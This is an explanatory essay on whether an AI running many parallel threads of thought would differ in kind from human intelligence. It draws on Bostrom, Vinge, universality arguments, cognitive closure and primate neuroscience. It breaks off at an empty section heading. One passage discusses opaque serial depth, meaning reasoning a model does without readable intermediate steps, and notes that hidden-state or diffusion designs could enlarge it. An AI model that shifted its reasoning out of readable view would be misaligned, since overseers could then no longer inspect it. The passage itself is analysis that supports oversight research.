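# Would an AI That Thinks Along Many Lines at Once Have a New Kind of Intelligence?

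## What is the claim, and what would count as a new kind of intelligence?

Superintelligence usually means a mind that does far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking. Some people who expect such a mind picture a very fast and very well-read person. Others picture a mind whose thoughts people could not have at any speed. One argument for the second picture starts from the fact that computers run many processes at the same time. An AI might think that way too, with several trains of deliberate thought running at once in one mind and exchanging results. This is called multithreaded cognition, after the "threads" of a computer program.

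The fuller argument is that a human can deliberate about roughly one thing at a time, while an AI might deliberate about many. It would probably also have a larger working memory, a longer attention span and better recall. It could study every subject in parallel, become expert in nearly all of them and notice connections that no specialist could see. It would resemble n minds working on one problem without the usual difficulties of collaboration, because its parts could share whole thoughts, whereas people lose some of the content when they put their thoughts into sentences. Together, these advantages might make a difference large enough to be called "qualitative".

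Someone could accept every step of that argument and still think the AI would have an enormously improved version of the same kind of intelligence humans have. They might expect it to solve, in a realistic time, problems that would occupy human mathematicians for centuries, but doubt that it could solve problems humans would never solve. Humans seem to differ from chimpanzees in this second way, since we solve problems that chimpanzees never would.

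Another response is that the label does not matter, because an AI that can outthink everybody is just as dangerous if its advantage is only one of quantity. This seems right about danger, but it leaves open what such an AI could discover and whether people could follow its reasoning.

The argument bundles four claims:

- An AI could run several threads of deliberate thought at once, and this would take it to places that one thread does not reach.
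- It could hold more in working memory, and so grasp ideas too large for a human head.
- It could recall more of what it knows, faster, at the moment when the knowledge is relevant.
- Its parts could communicate without putting their thoughts into words.

Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a thousand copies of a program can run as separate threads without ever communicating, and a search engine has excellent recall but, by itself, no train of thought.

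### Earlier statements of the idea

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made an early distinction between superhuman minds that differ from ours in degree and those that differ in kind. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a human one that simply runs faster. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed, though he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what. He doubted that a dog's mind, sped up enormously, would produce a single human insight even after a thousand years of experience, but added that cleverly rewiring it first might change that. For Vinge, then, the difference in kind depends on the wiring, and the dispute over threads is partly about whether extra threads count as more speed or as new wiring.

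The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a finer division in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguishing three kinds of superintelligence. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance across many general domains vastly exceeds that of any present system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

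A multithreaded AI does not fit neatly into any one of the three. It looks like a collective on the inside, and its admirers expect the collective to turn into quality once the parts share enough. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes and comments from an online reading group on the book, gives a reason to doubt this. A collective can help only where a task can be split up, and communication between its members adds overhead. A single mind of comparable total speed could do the parts of the task one after another without that overhead, so it should do at least as well. *Superintelligence 5* mentions one possible exception, that groups bring varied knowledge and approaches, but suggests that a fast single mind could vary its approach over time. If that is right, threads are a substitute for speed, though they would still matter a good deal to a mind that cannot get faster.

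Bostrom also listed ten advantages that digital minds might have, five in hardware and five in software, in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. On the hardware side, neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs through about two billion cycles. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, and processors can communicate optically at the speed of light. Computers can use more components than fit in a skull, and the components are more reliable. Bostrom puts the capacity of human working memory at about four or five chunks of information.

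On the software side, people can edit a digital mind and copy it, and the copies can share a goal. Engineers can give it dedicated modules for fields like programming, much as humans have dedicated machinery for vision. A billion copies could also synchronise their memories every hour, so that each knows what any of them has learned. Bostrom noted that the copies must store what they know in a common format for this to work, because minds with different formats could not easily swap thoughts.

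The hardware figures are measurements, although a neuron firing and a transistor switching do not do the same amount of work. Their implications for thinking are conjecture, and Bostrom wrote only that a larger working memory "might" let a mind intuitively grasp relationships that humans handle only by "plodding calculation".

Two years before Bostrom's book, Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) had come closest to the argument about threads. Computers were gaining power mostly by adding parallel processors, which do little to speed up a task whose steps must follow one another (Amdahl's law quantifies the limit). Sotala argued that the extra power could instead give a mind "something like a greater working memory equivalent", letting it pursue more trains of thought at once and take more things into account in a decision. He cited correlations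 between brain size and intelligence within rats, within humans and across species, but these are weak evidence for this particular point because they don't show what the extra tissue is doing.

Sotala's remark also treats two of the four claims as one. When two people each have half of a proof in mind, no single mind holds the whole proof. Threads likewise form a larger working memory only if something combines their contents, which makes communication between them very important. Sotala attributed human misunderstandings to differences in how people map words onto their own concepts. Copies of one digital mind would map words in nearly the same way. They could also send far more information per second than a person can read or hear, and in the extreme case they might join up and exchange thoughts directly.

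Sotala also reported an argument by the writer James Bach that corporations, universities and governments are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, and that AI would strengthen them without changing what kind of agents they are. Sotala replied in part that organisations become less efficient as they grow and cannot give themselves new mental modules.

### Threads, serial depth and working memory

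A thread is one train of thought or line of computation, carried out step by step. How much extra threads can help depends on a task's serial depth, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another because each needs the result of the last. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but 512 threads can add the numbers in pairs, then 256 can add the results in pairs, and so on, so the total is ready after ten rounds and the serial depth is ten. If a calculation instead has 1,000 steps, each of which squares the previous result and subtracts one, its serial depth with the obvious method is 1,000, because no thread can begin a step before the previous one is finished.

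Multithreaded cognition means several lines of deliberate reasoning that each go on for many steps and exchange results. This is more demanding than running many operations in parallel, which the brain does even when a person is following a single argument, with billions of neurons working at the same time. Bostrom pointed out that the brain has to work this way because neurons are so slow that whatever it does in under a second cannot involve much more than a hundred operations in sequence.

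Working memory is what a mind can hold ready and work on at one moment, as opposed to what it has stored. Psychologists count its contents in chunks, which are groups of items that memory treats as one unit. The digits 1 9 4 5 1 9 8 9 2 0 0 1 are twelve chunks to a person who sees only digits, but three to a person who sees the years 1945, 1989 and 2001. A familiar word is one chunk, and so is a familiar arrangement of pieces to a strong chess player. Because each chunk can give access to a large body of stored knowledge, a count of "four or five" is a poor measure of how much information is in use.

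A comment in *Superintelligence 5* points to a further ambiguity about working memory. If working memory is like a sheet of paper at one's elbow, people already have as much of it as they want, though it is badly integrated with the rest of their thinking. If it is more like juggling, with every idea held in mind acting on the others, then paper does not replace it, and it is less obvious that a machine would easily get more of it.

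Recall, unlike storage, means bringing knowledge into use when it is relevant. Most people have at some point known a fact well but failed to think of it in the conversation where it mattered.

### How a language model works

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a concrete example of machine thinking to compare with human thinking. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. It takes a stretch of text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The context window is the text that the model can take into account at once.

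The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, which a stack of layers revises one after another. Each layer includes attention, the step in which tokens take up information from one another. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) describes how the model computes three more lists from each token, called a query, a key and a value. The model compares a token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, and mixes in their values according to how well the keys match. This is how a pronoun can pick up information about the noun it stands for. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change when new tokens arrive, so the model stores them in the KV cache and reuses them for each new token.

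A KV cache is much larger than the text it is computed from. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), whose cache takes about 320 kibibytes per token. A prompt of 128,000 tokens then takes about 40 gibibytes, while the same prompt as plain text would take roughly half a megabyte. Contrasts like this make latent communication attractive, where models pass each other hidden states or KV caches instead of text. But the difference in size overstates how much the text leaves out, because the model computed the whole cache from the text, and an identical copy of the model could compute it again from the same text.

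*Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) explains why a language model can read a prompt's tokens together but must write its output one token at a time. All the tokens of a prompt are available from the start, and each layer needs only the output of the layer below, which is ready for every token at the same time. When writing, the model can't produce a token until it has produced the one before it. The number of layers is the same for a prompt of ten tokens as for one of a hundred thousand, so a long prompt adds a great deal of width to the computation but very little depth.

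*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without interpretable intermediate steps, such as the chain of thought a model writes before its answer. A standard model has to write out part of any reasoning that needs more steps than this. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that, in models whose parameters are public, its version of the measure mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly over recent years. Designs that reason in hidden states could increase opaque serial depth a lot.

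Google's DiffusionGemma is one exception to generating one token at a time. It drafts many tokens together and refines them over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the upper bound on its opaque serial depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if people can't read the intermediate drafts, and 1.1 times if they can.

An ordinary language model processes many tokens at once when it reads but follows a single thread when it writes. To get several threads, engineers run several copies or have one model write several continuations of the same text. The second option takes little compute at the start. *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) describes prefix caching, in which the system keeps the KV cache of a common opening and reuses it for every request that begins the same way. After that opening, one continuation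 can't use what another finds unless somebody builds a way to pass information between them.

### Three tests for a difference in kind

People who argue about whether an AI would have a new kind of intelligence often mean different things by "new kind", including these three. Two minds differ in principle if one can solve problems that the other could never solve, even with unlimited time and paper. They differ in practice if one can solve problems that the other could not solve in any realistic time. They differ in understanding if one can grasp as a whole an idea that the other can at best check piece by piece.

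Vinge's dog fails to reach human insight in a thousand years, and a thousand is plainly a stand-in for any number, so his example concerns the in-principle difference. Bostrom's quality superintelligence, as *Superintelligence 5* summarises it, does things that humans cannot do "in practice", which is a weaker requirement. His remark about intuition and plodding calculation is about understanding. The person who expects centuries of mathematics in a short time, but nothing forever out of human reach, affirms a practical difference and denies one in principle. (Whether universality, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory, rules out a difference in principle is a separate argument.)

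A simple case shows how much the tests' results can differ. Suppose one of two equally able people has a programmable calculator and the other has a pencil and unlimited paper. They do not differ in principle, because the person with the pencil can carry out every operation that the calculator performs.

There can easily be a practical difference between a pencil and a calculator. Suppose a task takes a billion multiplications. A person with a pencil, doing one a minute without sleep, would need about 1,900 years. A calculator that does a thousand a second would need less than twelve days. If the multiplications are independent, a thousand people with pencils could finish in about two years, and a determined government could close the remaining gap with more people. If each multiplication needs the result of the last, a thousand people are no faster than one. For splitting a restaurant bill,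 the calculator has almost no practical advantage. A practical difference is always relative to a task and a deadline, and it can be very narrow. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) classes the pocket calculator as a "savant", a system that greatly exceeds humans in only one or a few domains.

A calculator doesn't give its user any understanding by itself, and it can even hinder it. If someone multiplies 111,111,111 by itself on a calculator with a short display, it shows a rounded number and an exponent. Someone working with a pencil writes nine rows of ones, each shifted one place to the left, and adds up the columns to get 12,345,678,987,654,321. The columns contain one 1, then two, then three, up to nine and down again, so the person who wrote them out can easily see why the digits rise and fall.

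## If human minds are universal, can anything be above them?

The most direct argument against an AI having a new kind of intelligence comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine, modelled on a clerk working with pencil and paper, that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. He showed that a single machine of this type can imitate any other if the other machine's rules are written on its tape. A computer that can do this is called universal, or "Turing-complete". According to the Church–Turing thesis, which nobody has proved but nearly all computer scientists accept, a universal computer can perform every calculation that any step-by-step method could, given enough time and memory.

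Applied to minds, the argument goes:

1. A person with pencil, paper and enough time can carry out any computation.
2. Understanding something consists in carrying out the right computation.
3. So a person can understand anything that any mind can understand, and only a lack of time or memory can get in the way.

The science fiction writer Greg Egan told the philosopher Russell Blackford in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009) that his 1988 Amiga could do anything his 2008 iMac could do, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. The one exception was that the Amiga could not respond to outside events in real time. He suspected that minds are similar. Aliens with a billion-year-old culture might think faster than us and know far more, but he thought we could understand what they told us, given patience and "a very large notebook".

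In a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, the pseudonymous writer DragonGod describes the human brain as a universal learner. The concepts that no human can fully grasp seem to be ones that are too large for human working memory, and people can get round this with paper and computers. DragonGod doubts that any mind stands above ours in the way that a Turing machine stands above a finite state machine, which has a fixed number of internal states and no tape. A finite state machine can't, even in principle, check whether the brackets match in formulas of every length, because it has to count the open brackets and eventually runs out of states. A Turing machine can do this easily, and nobody has found a physical device that surpasses Turing machines in the same way.

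The physicist David Deutsch makes the most ambitious version of the argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers", able to create any explanation that any being could create. If another mind were only faster or had more memory, we could catch up by automating the work. If no amount of automation would help, part of the world would be inexplicable to us, and Deutsch sees little difference between believing that and believing in the supernatural. His claim goes beyond Egan's because it covers inventing explanations as well as following them. But Deutsch also holds that nobody yet knows how people invent explanations, so he has no theorem about it comparable to Turing's.

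### Can a person with paper carry out any computation?

A commenter on DragonGod's post objected that nothing finite is universal, because some programs will always be too big for it. This is correct, since brains and laptops have limited memory, and Turing's clerk is universal only with an endless supply of paper. The in-principle test assumes that supply, so the objection doesn't change the result, but it does show how generous the test is.

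A language model with 70 billion parameters does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it writes, or 140 billion operations. A person who did one operation a minute, without sleep, would need about 266,000 years to produce one token.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Greg Egan and the Incomprehensible* objected to this sort of reasoning. He granted that after 10^100 times the lifetime of the universe, he might produce a pile of notebooks containing something one could call an understanding, but he thought it "awfully disingenuous" to say that he could therefore understand the thing in principle. He added that some things might take more computation and storage than the universe contains. Those would be out of reach for an AI too, although an AI that could use more of the universe would get further.

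The first premise seems true, then, if "can" means what it means in Turing's theory.

### Does carrying out a computation bring understanding?

The second premise is harder to defend. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room with an English rule book for answering Chinese questions with Chinese symbols. To people outside, the room seems to contain a Chinese speaker, but Searle doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He wanted to show that running a program is not enough for understanding. The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and paper, does understand Chinese.

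Either verdict weakens the argument from universality. If Searle was right, understanding is more than computation and the second premise is false. If his critics were right, the second premise may be true, but the thing that understands the aliens' physics is the person together with the notebooks. The person is a small part of that system, and a new clerk could take over every morning without any loss. Likewise, someone who spent 266,000 years working out one token of a Finnish sentence would produce a word or part of a word without learning Finnish.

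A commenter in *Greg Egan and the Incomprehensible* made the same point with a chimpanzee. He thought that, given infinite time and paper, one could train a chimp to simulate a human brain, but there would still be a huge gap between chimps and humans. Perhaps nobody could train a chimp to do this, but if we wouldn't credit the chimp with the thoughts of the brain it simulates, we shouldn't credit ourselves with a superintelligence's thoughts just because we could simulate it.

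Egan could answer that he never meant blind execution. In the full *Aurealis* interview (2009), he says that "advanced" ideas in science and mathematics mostly come down to fairly simple manipulations of unfamiliar things, and that plenty of card games have more complicated rules than tensor calculus. Students often begin by following rules they don't understand and come to understand them after enough practice, so execution can lead to understanding, at least for tensor calculus.

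Whether a human mind can understand every idea despite its limited working memory depends on whether every idea can be divided into pieces that a person can learn one at a time and then treat as a unit. Harald Striepe, a reader of Blackford's post, doubted this. He thought that conscious understanding requires some "simultaneous modeling", which would mean that working memory has to keep several things active at once, not just store them. Suppose an idea has 30 parts, each of which affects all the others, and no smaller group of them makes sense alone. A person could check all 435 pairs on paper and still never understand the whole idea. There may be no ideas like this, but the argument from universality gives no reason to think there are none.

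### Where does universality begin?

Another of Blackford's readers pointed out that earthworms also have neurons and sensors, so by Egan's reasoning they should in theory be able to understand us. DragonGod answered a similar objection about ants. An ant's brain may well be Turing-complete, but nobody can teach an ant to build a universal computer, which humans invented and can learn to build. The relevant kind of universality is a property of the learning procedure, which is software, and the hardware matters much less. Chess programs show how much software can matter. Two that a third reader mentioned, Chessmaster and Rybka, run on the same hardware, but Rybka is about 400 rating points stronger. By the usual formula, Rybka would score about 91% against Chessmaster.

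The answer deals with ants and earthworms, but it relies on the claim that human learning is universal. That claim needs separate support, because Turing's result is about machines that somebody else programs.

Computing theory contains some universal problem solvers. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) discusses tasks where it is easy to check a proposed answer. Trying every possible answer is certain to succeed on these tasks, but it takes time exponential in the length of the answer. Leonid Levin and Ray Solomonoff showed that a single solver can do essentially as well on any such task as the best solver designed for it. Levin's method runs all possible programs side by side, gives shorter ones a larger share of the time, and stops when one produces an answer that passes the check.

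The word "essentially" leaves out a large slowdown. Each extra bit in a program's length halves the share of time the search gives it. If the best solver for a task is 100 bits long, about the length of 12 characters of text, the search takes about 2^100, or 10^30, times as long as running that solver directly.

A patient person could follow Levin's method by hand and would then be a universal solver of checkable problems, with no insight into any of them. Universality is therefore much easier to achieve than it sounds. DragonGod's view that there is no level above universality may be right about what a mind can solve eventually, but two universal solvers can still differ in speed by a factor of 10^30.

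Theorists have also defined an ideal learner called AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that learns and acts optimally across a wide range of environments. As Bennett (2022) explains, any agent that beats AIXI in one environment must do worse than it in some other. AIXI weighs hypotheses in a way that no computer can calculate exactly, so real systems can only approximate it. Humans and AIs both fall short of this ideal, and the theory gives no reason to think that humans are as close to it as anything can get.

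A commenter raised another objection by asking DragonGod whether a person with an IQ of 70, 80 or 90 is a universal learner. If there is a sharp line, where is it, and why would being ten points above it only save time? If the line is fuzzy, some future mind might be more of a universal learner than the cleverest human.

Deutsch's view seems to imply that everybody's mind is universal. DYEL's *Ted Chiang's Understand*, a podcast episode that introduces his theory, asks whether the dumbest person you know could really make new advances in quantum physics. Deutsch's answer should be yes, if the person wanted to badly enough and had the time. A commenter in *Greg Egan and the Incomprehensible* instead put the threshold for universality within the human range, arguing that the skill that matters is manipulating symbols reliably enough to get from one equation to the next, which some people can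 do and others can't.

The objection makes a sharp line sound stranger than it is. A clerk who answers yes-or-no questions, one per step of a long calculation, can reduce errors by answering each question many times and taking the majority answer. If the clerk is right 60% of the time and the mistakes are independent, it takes more than 500 attempts to bring the risk of error on a question below one in a million. At 90% accuracy, it takes only 23. At 50%, repetition doesn't help. Accuracy varies smoothly, but the ability to finish an arbitrarily long calculation appears suddenly just above 50%, and beyond that point more accuracy only saves time. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* similarly uses Turing-completeness as an analogy for general intelligence, since a set of rules for manipulating data either meets the requirement or doesn't.

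This answers the objection for people who follow instructions, but it does little for people who must think of something new, because a majority vote can only choose among ideas that someone has already had. Deutsch's argument needs a similar threshold for invention, and no one has shown that one exists.

The objection also assumes that one number can rank all minds. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that intelligence is not a single linear quantity, so even the most capable AI systems may sometimes fail at tasks that seem obvious, and a high IQ score doesn't guarantee broad ability. If that is right, it makes little sense to ask at what exact IQ universality begins, or whether an AI is simply "above" us.

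### Is there a complete list of ways to think?

Bernard Jennings also argues that intelligence has a ceiling, but for a different reason. He thinks that people who predict superintelligence mistake better equipment for a new cognitive architecture, and he would rather call such systems "super-equipped". He defines intelligence as the capacity to resolve incoherence under constraint, or roughly, to make something workable out of incomplete information, limited resources or conflicting demands. He derives eight modes from three types of constraint (resource, informational and structural) and four ways of resolving them (reallocation, reinterpretation, restructuring and reorganisation). He believes that these eight are complete, so an AI could run them faster and calibrate them better but could never find a ninth.

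The support for completeness looks thin. Three types and four mechanisms make twelve combinations, so Jennings has to rule out or merge some to reach eight. He also has to show that there are no other types or mechanisms. Part of his defence is that he can't conceive of a ninth mode, which is weak evidence when the question is whether there are ways of thinking that humans can't conceive of. To his credit, he says the ceiling holds only if the framework is correct.

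Even a complete list of basic operations would settle less than he suggests. A chess grandmaster makes only the kinds of moves a beginner can make, and every computer program consists of a few basic operations. Knowing all of these tells us very little about how much two players or two programs can differ.

Jennings also proposes testing whether a machine could in principle explain its result to people, given time and background. If it couldn't, he would hesitate to call the result intelligent, and he compares such a result to a proof that no other mathematician can follow. This conflates checking a result with understanding it, which are separate abilities in the case of long machine proofs.

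### Could some truths be closed to human minds?

The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Colin McGinn start from biology and reach the opposite conclusion to Deutsch. Chomsky distinguishes "problems", which human minds are equipped to solve, from "mysteries", which are beyond them. A rat can learn to turn right at every second junction of a maze, but no amount of training will teach it to turn right only at the prime-numbered junctions. Humans are organisms too, and Chomsky thinks the inborn structure that makes us good at some things, such as learning a language in early childhood, must make us bad or hopeless at others.

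McGinn defined the idea in "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989). A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that property. He argued that human minds are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. We are aware of consciousness through introspection but learn nothing about the brain that way, and when we perceive the brain, we never perceive consciousness in it. When we infer hidden causes from what we perceive, we only arrive at more physical things of the same sort. McGinn didn't think the missing property was magical, and he allowed that a differently built mind might understand it easily.

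The last step of McGinn's argument seems the weakest. Physicists have used mathematics and analogy to form concepts far from anything people perceive, such as the curvature of spacetime. He would need to show that these methods can't also lead to an explanation of consciousness.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with animals because a monkey can't understand questions about electrons, and so isn't baffled by them, while humans do understand the questions they supposedly can't answer. This weakens the analogy considerably. Still, many people can understand a question, such as why there is no general formula for solving fifth-degree equations, but never manage to follow the answer.

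Universality hardly conflicts with McGinn's claim, which is about which concepts a mind can form. A person could calculate correctly with a theory whose concepts they lack, like the clerk with the Finnish sentence. *Per reductionism, nothing should be fundamentally incomprehensible or fundamentally beyond reckoning* gives a version of universality that does conflict with closure. On this version, general intelligence is the ability to keep adding new concepts in a controlled way and to use them fluently to solve problems. If nobody had that ability, there should be parts of reality that no state of a human brain would amount to understanding.

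*Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?* offers some evidence that we do. It suggests that if general intelligence did not exist, animals' abilities would be more varied, and octopuses might often succeed by doing things humans could never understand. In practice, we seem able to work out what animals are doing.

This argument is reasonable but limited, because the animals are solving fairly simple problems. A commenter on DragonGod's post raised a broader doubt, asking what a human would observe if there were something humans couldn't grasp. If we couldn't even formulate the question, we might observe nothing. A very capable AI would be a better test than an octopus. If it kept succeeding at something, and patient efforts by both the AI and humans to explain the success kept failing, cognitive closure would look more likely.

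### A proof too long to read

Mathematics already has proofs that no person can take in. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases, which a computer checked. A commenter in *Greg Egan and the Incomprehensible* thought that humans might not have been able to prove the theorem without the program. The commenter also argued that anyone who can reliably get from one equation to the next can in principle follow a proof of any length, even if they can hold only a few equations in mind at a time.

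A 2016 proof by Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek takes this much further. It concerns Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers like 3, 4 and 5 where the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. It is possible to colour every number from 1 to 7,824 red or blue so that no triple is all one colour, but impossible to do so for the numbers up to 7,825. The computer-generated proof took up about 200 terabytes. Someone reading 25 characters a second, day and night, would need about 250,000 years to read it.

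A machine that writes such a proof doesn't pass the in-principle test for a new kind of intelligence, because each step follows from earlier ones by a simple rule, and a person with unlimited time and paper could find the steps and check them. It passes the practical test when compared with people using pencils, but not when compared with people using computers, since three mathematicians produced this proof with one program and checked it with another. In theory, even people with pencils might manage the checking, since a million of them could divide up the finished proof and read it all in about three months.

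The machine doesn't pass the test of understanding either. No person can see at a glance why the colouring fails at exactly 7,825, but neither can the program, which only ruled out the possibilities. A mind that differed from ours in understanding would have to see the reason as easily as we see why the digits of 111,111,111 squared rise and fall.

Some theorems may have no short explanation of why they are true. In any consistent formal system that covers ordinary arithmetic, no computable formula can use the length of a theorem's statement to set an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If such a formula existed, one could tell whether a statement was a theorem by searching all the proofs up to that limit, but Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no general method can do this. Some short statements therefore have only enormous proofs, for every mind. An AI that could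 hold 200 terabytes in mind at once might grasp such a proof as a whole, or it might just store a very long list of steps.

The argument from universality is strongest on the in-principle test, which is about solving problems and so doesn't require the premise that understanding is computation. If an AI is a computer program, a person with unlimited time and paper could run it by hand and get the same answers. But when nobody can check the answers to a question, a person who didn't already have the AI's program couldn't tell it apart from programs that give different answers. The argument also sets no limit on the practical difference. It applies to understanding only if the person doing the steps comes to grasp what they mean as a whole, and neither Egan nor Deutsch has shown that this must happen.

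## What made humans different in kind from chimpanzees?

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived several million years ago. A person can learn calculus and a chimpanzee can't, however much time and paper it gets. This is the only known case in which two closely related minds came to differ so much in ability. If humans gained their abilities by having more of what chimpanzees already have, an AI with more threads and memory than a person might also gain abilities that look new. If something else made the difference, the comparison gives much less reason to expect a new kind of intelligence.

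### A scaled-up primate brain

The human brain is very big, but it has about as many neurons as a typical primate brain of that size would. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by breaking brain tissue down into a liquid and counting the cell nuclei in it. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), she explains that a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times as large, because the neurons also get bigger, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only about 11 times as large. A rodent brain weighing 1.5 kilograms, like ours, would have about 12 billion neurons, and a typical primate brain of that weight would have about 93 billion. Her group counted 86 billion in humans.

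In her chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel predicts from brain size that chimpanzees have 28 billion neurons, about a third as many as humans. She suggests that a threefold difference could matter so much because neurons work in combination, so abilities might grow exponentially with their number, and that abilities might also jump when the number reaches some critical point. Humans have roughly three times as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas have roughly three times as many as baboons, but only humans developed algebra. A threshold would explain this, but so would anything else that changed on the way to humans and not on the way to gorillas.

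Elephants are a problem for the simplest version of this account. Herculano-Houzel had predicted that humans have more neurons than any other animal, but Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion in an African elephant. Nearly all of them were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. According to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, only 5.6 billion were in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, where humans have about 16 billion. Herculano-Houzel (2016), in *The human advantage*, therefore attributes our advantage to the number of neurons in the cortex. This revision is sensible, but it means that more neurons help only if they are in the right part of the brain.

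The human figure is also uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it comes from four men's brains, and that a later count of five elderly women's brains gave only 62 to 72 billion neurons. He thinks the average could be from 61 to 99 billion. Even 61 billion is more than twice the estimate for chimpanzees, so the gap between the species is probably real. But no one has a precise enough figure to support the claim that humans have just the number of neurons expected for a primate.

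*In the Light of Evolution* estimates from skull size that two of our extinct relatives, Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis*, had 76 to 90 billion neurons, about as many as we do. Neither left any sign of mathematics, and for most of its history our own species didn't either. A big brain may have been necessary for science, but it wasn't enough.

### Two things in mind, or three

Another explanation in terms of quantity is working memory. The anthropologist Dwight Read (2008) argues in *Working Memory* that chimpanzees can hold only two concepts in mind at once, or three at most. Part of his evidence comes from nut cracking. At Bossou in Guinea, a chimpanzee has to put the nut on a loose stone and hit it with another, so it must keep track of three objects. Seven of the 29 animals aged three or over never learned to do this, although they could watch the others. One seven-year-old put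 the nut on the stone and then hit it with her hand or foot. In the Taï forest in Ivory Coast, chimpanzees use roots and flat rocks as anvils, so they have only two objects to handle, and all of them crack nuts.

Read thinks a working memory of two or three items is too small for recursion, which means applying a procedure to its own result. Speakers do this when they put one clause inside another, as in "the man who knew the woman who built the boat". If working memory grew during human evolution, recursion might have become possible at some point, and much of grammar with it.

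Manrique, Read and Walker (2024), in *On some statistical and cerebral aspects of the limits of working memory*, explain why the step from two items in working memory to three could matter. With two, an animal can compare an unfamiliar creature with a predator it remembers, and run away if they look alike. But it can't also consider a third item, such as whether the creature can reach it. Manrique, Read and Walker argue that analogies, plans and beliefs about other minds all need at least three items.

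This is a clear account of how a small increase in quantity could produce a new ability, but the evidence that this happened is weaker. Read discusses other researchers who describe nut-cracking as two steps with two objects each, first placing the nut on the anvil and then hitting the nut with the hammer. If they are right, nut-cracking doesn't require holding three things in mind, and the seven failures need another explanation.

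Human children pose a more serious difficulty. Manrique and colleagues say that the working memory of chimpanzees never gets beyond that of a child of three or four. But children that age talk in sentences, and chimpanzees don't. If the comparison is correct, the number of items they can hold in memory can't be what keeps chimpanzees from having language. Manrique and colleagues also say that human adults can hold about four items but do as well as if they could hold seven, because they silently repeat and rearrange them, while chimpanzees get no such boost. That is a difference in how a mind uses its memory, which is hard to describe as only a difference in amount.

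Another version puts the decisive change much later. *Working Memory, its Executive Functions, and the Emergence of Modern Thinking* (Coolidge and Wynn, 2005) proposes that a genetic mutation between 60,000 and 130,000 years ago improved either working memory in general or only the part that stores speech sounds. This would help explain why big brains existed for so long before modern behaviour, but the mutation is a conjecture based on psychology and archaeology.

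### Ayumu and the students

In the best-known experiment on the other side, a young chimpanzee beat university students at a memory test. Inoue and Matsuzawa (*Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, 2007) taught six chimpanzees to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the hardest version, five numerals appeared for a fraction of a second before white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in numerical order. A player who guessed would succeed once in 120 attempts.

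When the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds, the students and a chimpanzee called Ayumu both got about 80% right, according to Science News' *Chimp Champ*. At 210 milliseconds, too brief for them to look around the screen, the students' score fell to 40% while Ayumu's stayed near 80%. His mother, Ai, did worse than the average student.

People often cite this as proof that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, which would count against Read's argument, but Ayumu had much more practice than the students. He had begun learning the numerals at four and did ten sessions of this test, while each of the nine students did one session of 50 trials. When other researchers let two people practise, their accuracy matched Ayumu's, and in another experiment two practised students did substantially better than he had. A further study found that humans can do better than the original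 experiment suggested but that chimpanzees can do better still. These studies had so few participants that it would be rash to say which species has the better working memory.

Even a clear win for Ayumu would be weak evidence about reasoning. Inoue and Matsuzawa compare his ability to eidetic imagery, the ability to keep a detailed picture in mind after a glance, which some young children have and later lose. Keeping a picture of five numerals is different from working out how five things affect one another. But Ayumu's performance does cast doubt on the claim that chimpanzees can hold only one to three items. Manrique and colleagues reply that the chimpanzees' average fits their estimate, but an average can't explain how one animal gets five positions right four times out of five. He may, however, have remembered the whole display as a single chunk.

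### Learning from others

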